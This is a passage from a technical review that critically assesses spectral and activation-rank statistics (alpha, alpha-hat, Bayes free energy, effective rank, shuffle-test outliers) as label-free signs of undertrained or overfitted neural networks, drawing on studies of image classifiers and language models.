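The survey also compared a poor model, GPT, with a good one, GPT2-small. Both are early OpenAI language models with the same number of layers, but Martin, Peng and Mahoney say that OpenAI trained GPT on a deficient dataset. Some of GPT's layers had alphas as high as 12, while GPT2-small's were all at or below 6, which fits the rule that a layer above 6 is undertrained. Alpha-hat, which is meant to be lower for better models, was 7.01 for GPT, 9.62 for GPT2-small and above 7.01 for all three larger GPT2 models, so the worst of the five models had the best score. The largest eigenvalues of some of GPT's layers were unusually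 small, which lowered its alpha-hat.

Alpha-hat ranked good image classifiers well but failed to identify the undertrained language model. Plain alpha identified it, but Martin, Peng and Mahoney concede that alpha is worse at ranking good models. Among the three larger GPT2 models, average alpha barely changed with size (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). The success with GPT also rests on a single comparison, and the researchers knew beforehand which model was worse.

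A small image classifier had two layers with alphas far above 6, and a compressed version of it had none. Martin, Peng and Mahoney infer that compression repaired two undertrained layers. However, the compressed version was slightly less accurate, classifying 91.02% of test images correctly compared with 91.45% for the original.

### When groups and totals disagree

In 2020 a contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked entrants to predict trained networks' performance on new data. The contest used roughly 150 small image classifiers, which varied far more in quality than popular public models do. The organisers grouped the networks by depth and, within each group, varied training settings such as batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training).

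Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, re-analysed these models and found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, three shallow networks might have alphas of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 and accuracies of 84, 82 and 80%, while three deep networks have alphas of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 and accuracies of 94, 92 and 90%. At each depth, a lower alpha goes with a higher accuracy, so tau is -1. The six networks together form 15 pairs. In the 6 pairs of equal depth, the network with the lower alpha is more accurate, as the theory predicts, but in the 9 mixed pairs it is less accurate, so the overall tau is $(9-6)/15 = 0.2$.

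Among the contest models that read house numbers, alpha was lower in the more accurate models within each group, with an average tau of -0.63, but higher in the more accurate models across all the groups together. According to classical theory, better networks have smaller weights. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, however, the better networks tended to have larger weights within all ten groups from the two contest tasks. The trend agreed with the theory only when Martin and Mahoney combined the house-number groups.

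Martin and Mahoney argue that alpha-hat succeeds because it multiplies two quantities whose errors cancel. The paradox disappears for the house-number models, but the results for the other task, sorting small photographs into ten categories, count against this explanation. In five of that task's six groups, alpha-hat had almost no relation to accuracy, with taus between -0.06 and 0.10. In the sixth, tau was 0.70, which is the wrong direction. Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of these models were overtrained, in which case alpha-hat fails on the kind of faulty model that a tester would want to catch.

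Plain alpha did better on the photographs, with an average tau of -0.41. But the averages exclude all layers with an alpha of 8 or more, which by the usual rule are the most undertrained. The reason given is that a power law fits such layers badly.

### Language models

In a more controlled test, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022, *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*) trained 360 models to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), and the width and depth of the network. They compared 28 statistics with each model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its translations match human ones.

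They also distinguished test accuracy from the generalisation gap, which earlier work had often confused. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, and a model with a small gap can still perform badly on both. For example, a model with 2% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 8 points, while a model with 15% and 18% has a gap of only 3 points but a much worse test error.

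Statistics based on the size of the weights followed the gap and often ranked models in the reverse order of their quality, while statistics based on the shape of the spectrum followed quality itself. The best shape statistics came from fitting the tail with an exponential, $e^{-\lambda x}$, or with a power law that an exponential eventually cuts off, $x^{-\beta}e^{-\lambda x}$. In both cases the useful number was $\lambda$, which is smaller when the tail is heavier. Pure power laws did less well, which agrees with Thamm and colleagues' finding that they usually fit trained layers badly. Yang and colleagues advise against using a power-law exponent where the fit is poor, which they say typically happens when alpha is above 4.

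The trends held best among well-tuned models. When Yang and colleagues added models trained with very large learning rates, Simpson's paradox appeared again. They note that training a model less well can reverse the relation between a statistic and accuracy. This is a drawback for a method meant to detect undertraining.

They also tried the statistics on 51 public language models, and none had a particularly strong rank correlation with quality. Even that test partly measured size, because it assumed that the larger models in each series were better. A grid of 24 small BERT models of varying width and depth shows why this is risky. The $\lambda$ of the cut-off power law correctly ranked wider models higher, but it also wrongly ranked shallower models higher. A measure of how badly the cut-off power law fits the spectra gave the correct trend for both width and depth.

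### Acting on the diagnosis

If a high alpha marks an undertrained layer, training that layer harder should improve the model. Trying this is a better test than finding another correlation, because the experimenter changes the layer's training and measures the effect.

Zhou, Pang and colleagues tested a method called TempBalance in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (2023). It periodically measures the tail of each layer's weight spectrum during training, then raises the learning rate for layers with light tails and lowers it for layers with heavy ones. They report that TempBalance gave better test performance than ordinary gradient descent, carefully tuned penalties on large weights, and several leading optimisers.

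*Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning* (2024) adapts the method to models with little training data. It raises the learning rate above the base rate for layers whose alpha is above the network's average and lowers it for layers whose alpha is below, by an amount that depends on the distance from the average. This schedule worked better than other layer-by-layer schedules.

These results suggest that differences in alpha between the layers of one network are informative. They provide little evidence about fixed thresholds, because the methods compare each layer with its neighbours and would not adjust a network whose layers all had an alpha of 8. The gains may also arise because layers need different learning rates depending on their position or shape, and position and shape also affect alpha. Giving each layer the rate meant for another layer would help to separate these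 explanations.

Pruning a layer may do little harm because the layer is undertrained or because its task is simple, so Hu and colleagues' pruning results don't settle the matter either.

### A free energy for the last layer

The statistics described so far came from physics or trial and error. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, instead derive one from Bayesian statistics. They split a network into its last layer, with weight matrix $W$, and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a list of features.

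The marginal likelihood of a fixed set of features is the average probability of getting the correct training answers when the last layer's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The Bayes free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a low free energy means that this average probability is high.

Calculating this normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid that by assuming that the network fits its training data exactly and that $W$ is the smallest matrix that does so. If $\Phi$ holds the features of all training examples and $Y$ the correct answers, then $\Phi W = Y$. The free energy has one term for how large the weights must be to turn $\Phi$ into $Y$, and this becomes the sum of the squared entries of $W$. A second term measures the volume that the features span. Because $\Phi$ and $W$ multiply to $Y$, that volume depends only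 on $Y$ and $W$. The part that depends on $Y$ is the same for all models trained on the same data, so it drops out of any comparison between them. For a last layer with $m$ outputs, what remains is

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\ln\det(W^\top W) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how narrow the bell curve is, and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of the exponential fits.

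The formula gets simpler in terms of eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. Let $A$ be the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues (their sum divided by $m$) and $G$ their geometric mean (the $m$-th root of their product). Then

$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda A - \ln G + \ln 2\pi - \ln\lambda\right)$$

The value of $\lambda$ that makes this smallest is $1/A$. Substituting it gives

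$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \ln 2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{A}{G}$$

So at its best setting, the free energy is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The ratio is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal and grows as they spread out. The eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 have an arithmetic mean of 3.75 and a geometric mean of 2.83, so the ratio is 1.33 and the free energy is 1.56. Replacing the 8 with 80 makes the tail heavier and raises the ratio to 4.32. The free energy rises to 2.15, which is worse.

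Wilson and colleagues examine why heavy tails go with good models. They assume that the spectrum follows the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, in which $\kappa$ sets how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other and $\beta$ sets how fast the far tail dies away. They call $\kappa/\beta$ the heaviness and show that the free energy is lowest at one particular heaviness. In their formulas, though, heaviness is proportional to the average eigenvalue (measured from the smallest one), so it describes the size of the weights as much as the shape of the tail. Surprisingly, when the heaviness is held at that value, the free energy keeps falling as $\kappa$ and $\beta$ grow together, and the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law, which has no heavy tail.

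They explain the puzzle by arguing that a network that has fitted complicated data generally cannot have a pure-noise spectrum. Among such networks, the free energy favours those whose spectra stay closest to noise. On this account, a heavy tail looks more like a departure from noise that fitting the data requires than a sign of having learned well. This is hard to reconcile with the older rule that, at least down to an alpha of 2, a heavier tail means a better model.

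### Ranking models by free energy

Wilson and colleagues first tested the free energy on image classifiers from torchvision, a public library, all trained on ImageNet photographs. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from -1 to 1. A lower free energy should mean a better model, so the ideal correlation is -1. Across several families of classifiers, the correlation was -0.71.

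That figure leaves out two kinds of model for which the free energy did not work. One is models that use dropout just before the last layer, which may prevent that layer from developing the relevant structure. The other is vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture borrowed from language models. Wilson and colleagues suggest that splitting vision transformers into features and a last layer may be too crude. An analyst can recognise a vision transformer from its weights, but can't tell from the weights alone whether a model was trained with dropout, because dropout has no weights of its own.

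The table gives Spearman's correlation with accuracy for three statistics, each calculated across all the models in the row. All three should be negative.

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Alpha-hat | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, in the versions from the 2021 survey | 0.48 | -0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current models without dropout before the last layer, except vision transformers | -0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
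| Current models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | -0.45 | -0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

No statistic works in every row. Alpha-hat's success in the 2021 survey did not carry over to current models, even within a single family. Its correlation for the ResNets went from -1.00 with the old weights to -0.20 with the new ones. The architectures are the same, so the difference must come from training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer models so heavily that the older statistics no longer capture what matters. The same could happen to the free energy when training methods change again.

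Alpha, the statistic behind the usual rule for undertrained layers, is the worst predictor of test accuracy. It was higher in the more accurate models in three of the four rows and nearly unrelated to accuracy in the fourth.

The shape of the last layer may also partly explain the result of -0.71. For pure noise, the ratio $A/G$ depends only on how many rows the matrix has per column. ImageNet models have 1,000 outputs, so random matrix theory gives a ratio of about 2.5 for a random last layer with 1,024 features and about 1.35 for one with 2,048. A wider last layer therefore has a lower free energy even before training, and larger, more accurate classifiers often have wider last layers. This cannot explain differences between models whose last layers have the same shape, and Wilson and colleagues do find strong correlations within most families. But the families are small. The Wide ResNet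 family has only two models to rank, so all seven statistics that they compare score exactly 1 or -1 on it.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, free energy had a correlation of -0.66 with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage. Across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, was -0.77.

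With six models, a rank correlation must have an absolute value of about 0.89 or more to be significant at the 5% level. If free energy were unrelated to accuracy, a correlation at least as strong as Pythia's, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as strong as Qwen's about 10% of the time. These results are compatible with a real relationship, but six models are too few to establish one.

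Model size is a further problem, because larger models in a series are usually more accurate and anyone with the weights file can count the parameters. A spectral statistic is useful here only if it adds information about accuracy beyond the parameter count, for example by identifying the more accurate of two models of equal size. Neither series tests this, because no two models in the same series are the same size. Language models also have more outputs than features, which requires a change to the formula. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the changed formula does not strictly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features.

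### Following one training run

Comparing snapshots of one model avoids many of these problems, because the architecture, the data and the shapes of the matrices stay the same. Wilson and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet50, for 200 epochs (passes through its data) and examined saved snapshots of two Pythia models. In all of these runs, the correlation between free energy and test error was 0.93 to 0.99.

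For the image classifiers, however, they chose $\lambda$ with the help of the test data. They found the epoch at which the test error was lowest, set $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the average eigenvalue at that epoch, and used this value for the whole run. Rearranging the formula shows what this does:

$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\lambda A - \ln \lambda A) + \ln\frac{A}{G} + \ln 2\pi\right]$$

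The term in round brackets is smallest when $\lambda A = 1$, and the choice of $\lambda$ makes that happen at the best epoch. The average eigenvalue fell during training, so this term fell until the best epoch and rose afterwards, whatever the shape of the spectrum. The test error of a model that starts to overfit also falls and then rises, so the close match is partly a result of how $\lambda$ was chosen.

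Only the $\ln(A/G)$ part of the formula needs no test data. When Wilson and colleagues recalculated $\lambda$ from the weights at each epoch, which leaves only this part, the correlation for the image classifiers became very poor. They also report that test error was lowest when the heaviness reached its theoretical optimum, but that optimum depends on $\lambda$, so the agreement follows from the same choice of $\lambda$. They list the need to set $\lambda$ afterwards as a limitation. Nobody has yet worked out the right value in advance, which would make it possible to stop training before overfitting without any test data.

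For the Pythia models, recalculating $\lambda$ at each step worked as well, so the tracking needed no labels. The task was also easier because the test error mostly fell as training went on, so any quantity that changes steadily, including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with it. The choice of matrix also mattered. In Pythia-12B, the free energy of the attention matrices that compare words with each other changed in the wrong direction in most layers.

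Yang and colleagues provide better evidence, from translation models, that a weight spectrum can track test performance during training. They fitted the $\lambda$ of the cut-off power law using only the weights, and it fell as the BLEU score rose. It also tracked the score in runs without dropout, where the models overfitted, so it did not merely reflect elapsed time. The models were small and the task was narrow, but someone with saved snapshots of a similar run could reasonably use $\lambda$ as a warning sign. Someone who has downloaded only the final model could not use it this way, because they have no earlier snapshots to compare.

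### Judging a single model

Free energy doesn't provide a threshold for judging a single model. Its derivation drops a term that depends on the training data, so a value of 1.6 may be good for one dataset and bad for another. The derivation also assumes that the model has fitted its training data, which is part of what a test for undertraining is meant to check. An untrained last layer can even score very well, since $A/G$ is only about 1.15 for the pure-noise matrix with four rows per column.

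When Wilson and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels, the size of the free energy did not distinguish the untrained network from the trained ones. It tracked the test error only after they restricted the comparison to epochs at which the network had fitted the shuffled labels.

The comparison of GPT with GPT2-small supports treating an alpha above 6 as a sign of undertraining, but the compressed image classifier doesn't, because it lost its two high-alpha layers without becoming more accurate. Nobody in these studies set the threshold in advance, applied it to a mix of sound and undertrained models, and counted the mistakes. Without such a count, an alpha above 6 is a reason to look at a layer more closely, but it doesn't establish that the model is undertrained.

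A network's weights can predict its test accuracy when the predictor is trained on enough networks with known accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) tested this with a collection of 120,000 small image classifiers. Using only simple statistics of the weights, its predictors explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among networks they weren't trained on. They could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was absent from the predictors' training. But this method needs a large collection of similar models with known accuracies, so it isn't label-free, and nobody has such a collection for large language models.

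## Activation rank as a sign of undertraining

Researchers cannot yet tell from weight spectra alone whether a single model is undertrained, so some look at the activations instead. A network that has learned little may respond to every input with a mix of the same few features. Its activations then vary in only a few directions, so their effective rank is low.

### Origins in image models

The approach comes from research on image models that learn without labels. In joint-embedding training, a network is trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. It could do this by giving nearly the same output for every photograph, so the training methods include safeguards against this. Even so, the outputs sometimes vary in only a few directions, which researchers call dimensional collapse. The training loss is a poor measure of how useful the outputs are.

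In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed computing the effective rank of a network's outputs on 25,600 unlabelled images. They tested this on 110 models trained with five methods. Within each method, models with higher-rank outputs generally classified images better, even on datasets they had not trained on. Choosing training settings by rank gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them with labels.

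The reasoning rests partly on a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which implies that a linear classifier can fit its training examples better when its inputs have a higher rank. But good performance requires more than fitting the training examples, and Garrido and colleagues call a high rank necessary for it, not sufficient. On a dataset of car photographs, the best network trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also warn that rank can be compared only between runs of the same method.

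Alpha-ReQ, a related measure that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from the largest to the smallest. It needs only unlabelled inputs, but it assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that this assumption fails when the outputs have collapsed, which is when a tester most needs the measure. LiDAR, which Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the variation between inputs with the variation between altered versions of the same input, so it needs several versions of each input. Photographs are easy to crop or recolour, but text has no standard equivalent.

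### From activations to a number

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied RankMe and alpha-ReQ to language models. They ran each model on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's activations at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. The effective rank comes from the eigenvalues' shares, and alpha-ReQ is the exponent $a$ in

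$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$$

If a layer has 1,000 coordinates and its eigenvalues follow this law exactly, its effective rank is about 180 when $a$ is 1, but only about 5 when $a$ is 2. With 2,000 coordinates and $a$ still at 1, the effective rank rises to about 277. Alpha-ReQ is therefore easier to compare between models of different widths.

Alpha-ReQ is easily confused with the tail exponent alpha, but one falls as the other rises. If the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-a}$, where $a$ is alpha-ReQ, the eigenvalue density is proportional to $\lambda^{-(1+1/a)}$. An alpha-ReQ of 1 therefore corresponds to a tail exponent of 2, and an alpha-ReQ of 0.5 to a tail exponent of 3. A large alpha-ReQ means a heavy tail and a low effective rank.

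The result also depends on whether the analyst centres the activations by subtracting their average. Suppose the activations have 100 coordinates, a variance of 1 in every direction, and an average of length 30. With centring, the effective rank is 100. Without it, the average raises one eigenvalue to 901, and the effective rank is 2.2. The original RankMe formula uses the singular values of the uncentred matrix, which gives about 58. Li and colleagues use centred eigenvalues, which gives 100, and also call the result RankMe.

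The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, measured the average effective rank across the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It was about 165 on Wikipedia text and about 50 on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures. They excluded the first token position, which tends to attract a large share of the model's attention whatever it contains and can distort the covariance.

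These choices seem to affect the rank's value more than its trend. When Li and colleagues varied the number of passages, their length and their source, or looked at other layers, the rank still rose and fell at about the same points in training. An analyst can use any reasonable settings to follow one model over time, but should check how each group computed the rank before comparing values from two papers.

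### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured activation rank in saved snapshots of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models, and found that it rises for only part of training. Low rank is therefore not a reliable sign of undertraining, because if it were, rank should rise steadily as a model learns.

The rank falls sharply in a short opening phase, while the learning rate is still increasing. An OLMo-2 model from this phase produces repetitive text with little relation to the prompt. The rank then grows two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. It falls again in the compression-seeking phase, as the variance concentrates in the leading directions. The training loss falls almost steadily throughout, so it doesn't reveal these changes in rank.

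The phases coincide with different kinds of learning. Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest matching phrase in the training data and predicts whatever usually follows it. The predictions agreed most closely near the end of the entropy-seeking phase, which suggests that the models were memorising short phrases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly in the compression-seeking phase, while the rank was falling.

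A simplified linear network suggests why rank rises and then falls. Li and colleagues show that each direction in this network grows at a rate proportional to its current size, and that the network learns common tokens before rare ones. While it is separating the common tokens, its activations spread into more directions, so the rank rises. If it has fewer coordinates than tokens, it eventually runs out of unused directions and has to encode the rare tokens along those already in use. The largest of these grow fastest, so the rank falls. The final fall disappeared when they made all tokens equally common or gave the network enough coordinates. Real language models have far fewer coordinates than tokens, and some tokens are much more common than others, so the explanation is plausible, though a linear network is much simpler than a language model.

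The activation rank of a single snapshot is ambiguous because the same rank can occur early in training, when the model can barely write, and again near the end. In all six models for which Li and colleagues report figures, a lower rank went with higher accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz, with correlations between -0.62 and -0.89. A simple test for undertraining would assume the opposite. The correlations don't show that reducing the rank improves accuracy, because SciQ accuracy also improved while the rank was rising. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

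They also tested which directions the models use. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, about chance level. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849. They take this as a reason to use measures that cover the whole spectrum. But effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance, and in this test removing the directions with the largest shares did not reduce accuracy.

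### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, and this changes the rank again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through three stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Rises |
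| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by an automatic check | Falls |

They suggest that the rank rises in supervised fine-tuning because the model memorises particular instructions and answers. Their indirect evidence comes from fine-tuning snapshots of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. Snapshots with more pretraining did better on new examples resembling the fine-tuning data, but their performance on a different dataset levelled off or fell slightly.

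The fall during reinforcement learning came with less varied answers. With 16 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the model solved more problems after 2,400 steps than it had before reinforcement learning, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer. The training had apparently made good answers more likely and unusual ones rarer.

A tester who compares two healthy chat models built on the same base model might therefore find different ranks only because one developer ended training with reinforcement learning and the other didn't. Tülu is only one model, so we don't know how large this difference normally is.

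### Predicting what a model can still learn

The best evidence that low rank can indicate undertraining is a small experiment in *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained a small language model four times on about a trillion tokens, changing only the peak learning rate, then gave all four versions the same mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%.

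| Peak learning rate | MMLU after pretraining | Effective rank after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 27.92% | 21.98 | 36.31% |
| 0.002 | 27.67% | 20.19 | 33.95% |
| 0.001 | 26.87% | 14.22 | 29.02% |
| 0.0004 | 27.50% | 7.81 | 27.55% |

After pretraining, the four versions scored about the same on the exam, but their activation ranks differed almost threefold. The version with the lowest rank then gained almost nothing from mid-training, a failure the exam had not revealed, while the version with the highest rank gained more than 8 percentage points.

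Zhao and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it has clear limits. The four versions fall in the same order by learning rate as by rank, so anyone who knew the training settings could have made the same prediction, though someone with only the weights could not. The exam was also a weak baseline, because all four versions scored close to guessing, where small differences are mostly noise. The comparison also omits the pretraining loss, which might have predicted the outcome just as well.

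### The study of 108 small models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models with the OLMo design, in six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters (excluding token embeddings), and varied the amount of data and the training settings. Their main statistic is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This statistic describes weights rather than activations, and they express it as a percentage of the largest possible rank.

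Models with a higher rank usually had a lower loss on text like the training data (Spearman correlation -0.70), but after adjusting for all the training settings, the correlation shrank to -0.13 in one of the study's analyses and -0.26 in another. The rank also did not improve predictions based on model size, computing power and amount of data.

The experiments show how training settings could produce the raw correlation:

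- **Batch size.** Larger batches gave a higher rank, especially in small models. The loss fell at first and then rose again, so the largest batches combined a high rank with a worse loss.
- **Weight decay.** A stronger penalty on large weights also raised the rank, but the smallest models had a lower loss with a weak penalty.
- **Learning rate.** The peak learning rate changed the loss considerably and the rank very little. Keeping the rate relatively high at the end of training raised the rank and made the loss worse.
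- **Amount of data.** More data went with both a higher rank and a lower loss. This probably explains part of the overall correlation, although these runs also used larger batches.

Activation rank helps predict model quality because some settings that raise it also improve the model, but it isn't decisive, since other settings change only one of the two or raise one while lowering the other. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a high rank only means a matrix spreads its strength over many directions, as a random matrix also does.

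Small Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, and earlier researchers blamed a collapse in the rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except for one difference in how the layers apply attention. Its rank did not collapse, and the model did not get worse. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank and still did not get worse. The rank declined gradually in this version but had dropped abruptly in Pythia, so a sudden drop may be a better warning sign than a low value.

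Low rank did reveal one weakness that was not visible in the original loss. Some of the 4-million-parameter models trained with little weight decay had a good loss but an extremely low rank. Their loss became much worse after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested activations, using the last layer at the last token, as Li and colleagues did. The raw correlation had the opposite sign, with models of higher activation rank having higher loss (correlation 0.77). Model size may be the reason, since the correlation fell to -0.01 after a linear adjustment for size and amount of data. An adjustment based on a fitted scaling law left it at 0.73, but adjusting for all the training settings brought it to -0.12.

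One result is more favourable to Zhao and colleagues. When activation rank was added to model size, computing power and data as a predictor of loss after fine-tuning, the share of variation explained rose by about 7 percentage points for Python code and 3 for mathematical text. These gains are small, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that no measure they tried consistently predicts fine-tuning results. All their models are also tiny by current standards. They advise comparing ranks only between models with matched training settings, and never stopping a training run just because the rank is falling.

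### A model that forgot language

Roger and colleagues give a clear example of rank falling as a model suffered real damage. They retrained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, converting each measurement to one of 1,024 tokens and including no text in the training data. At each checkpoint they measured the rank on both time series and Wikipedia text. For comparison, they trained a second copy from random weights. The figures are averages over all layers.

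| Starting point | Input | Rank at the start | Rank later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on language | Wikipedia text | About 165 | About 25 |
| Pretrained on language | Time series | About 50 | About 27 |
| Random weights | Time series | About 440 | About 10, within 500 steps |

On Wikipedia text, the pretrained copy's rank fell by 85% while its perplexity rose. The copy was losing its ability to model language, and its activations distinguished texts along fewer directions than before. On time series, the same copy ended with almost the same rank, about 27, but its forecasts had improved.

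An untrained network can have a high activation rank. Before training, the copy with random weights had a rank of about 440 out of a possible 1,024, far above that of the pretrained model on either input. Its forecasts improved as its rank fell sharply. A rule that treats low rank as a sign of undertraining would have rated the untrained network above the trained ones.

The average over layers also hides some of the change. In the pretrained copy, the rank on time series fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones. Roger and colleagues interpret this as the model reusing its middle layers for the new task. A tester who measured only the last layer would have seen only the fall in rank.

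### What a low rank can mean

A low activation rank may come from useful compression, as in the later part of pretraining, when models became better at factual questions. It may also come from a collapse in which the model treats different inputs too similarly, as in the repetitive early snapshots of OLMo-2, or from forgetting, as in the retrained Qwen model. These cases can't be told apart by rank alone, because it measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions, not whether those directions are useful for the task.

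A medical imaging study supports Garrido and colleagues' warning against comparing ranks across training methods. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on brain scans in four ways and then fine-tuned them to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random patient above a random healthy person. The network with the highest rank through most of its layers had an AUC of 0.835. The best network had an AUC of 0.945, although fine-tuning had concentrated its activations in fewer directions.

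Comparing the fine-tuned model with a trusted base model is more informative. The tester can run both on the same text and measure their activation ranks in the same way. A fall from 165 in the base model to 25 in the fine-tuned one would be a reason to investigate, especially if the developer claims that the model still handles ordinary language. The comparison needs no labels, but it requires the base model, and reinforcement learning can lower the rank of a healthy model too.

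For language models, the tester should also measure perplexity on the same text. Image researchers turned to rank because their training loss revealed little, but perplexity, like rank, needs no human labels, because the text contains the correct next word. Perplexity would have shown the Qwen model's forgetting directly. Activation rank is more useful if it can show something that perplexity misses, such as how much a model can still learn. The main evidence that it can is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with four training runs.

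## Overfitting and outliers in shuffled weight matrices

Training can also go on for too long. Prakash and Martin's digit classifier got worse on unseen images while its training accuracy stayed essentially perfect. They propose detecting this from the final weights alone, by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and checking whether the result still differs from noise.

### Grokking and anti-grokking

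In grokking, a network reaches close to perfect accuracy on its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them quite suddenly. Most experiments stop at this point. Prakash and Martin continued theirs and found that accuracy on new examples eventually fell again, a phase they call anti-grokking. They first described it in a workshop paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), and have since studied it in three networks.

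The digit network has three weight matrices and trained on 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times their usual size. Another network, a one-layer transformer, learns modular addition. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The largest network is an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2 that learns invented facts about 2,000 entities. It has to combine pairs of facts, such as that Ann works for Bob and that Bob lives in Rome, to answer where Ann's employer lives.

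The figures in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) show that test accuracy fell only partway to chance in the two smaller networks. It fell to about 50% for digits, where guessing gives 10%, and averaged 68% for modular addition, where guessing gives less than 1%. The paper nevertheless says that accuracy fell back to chance in both.

### The shuffle test

For each layer, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of the weight matrix, keeping its shape. It then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix and fits the Marchenko-Pastur law, the spectrum expected of pure noise, to the bulk of them. An eigenvalue counts as a "correlation trap" if it exceeds the upper edge of the fitted law by more than a margin for chance fluctuations. Well-trained layers have many outliers before shuffling, but Prakash and Martin expect no traps afterward, because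 shuffling destroys the learned arrangement of the weights.

The table shows how many traps they found in the two smaller networks.

| Network and layer | While memorising | At peak test accuracy | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digits with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
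| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the GPT-2-style model, traps appeared around when the test loss was lowest, and their number grew as accuracy fell. Prakash and Martin report the same order with other random seeds and repeated shuffles, although the counts varied.

Alpha was less consistent than the trap count. As accuracy fell, average alpha dropped from 2.9 to 1.1 in the digit network but rose from 2.0 to 3.9 in the modular addition network. Trap counts rose in both, so they are the better warning sign for someone with snapshots from a run like these.

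Prakash and Martin value the zero trap counts in the memorising phase because they distinguish early memorisation from late overfitting, which can look the same in the accuracy curves. But a network in the early phase has memorised its training data and does badly on new examples, which is what most people mean by overfitting. Someone who downloaded such a network and tested it would find no traps, so the test would miss the problem. They accept this limit, and say that overfitting need not always produce traps.

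### The two controls

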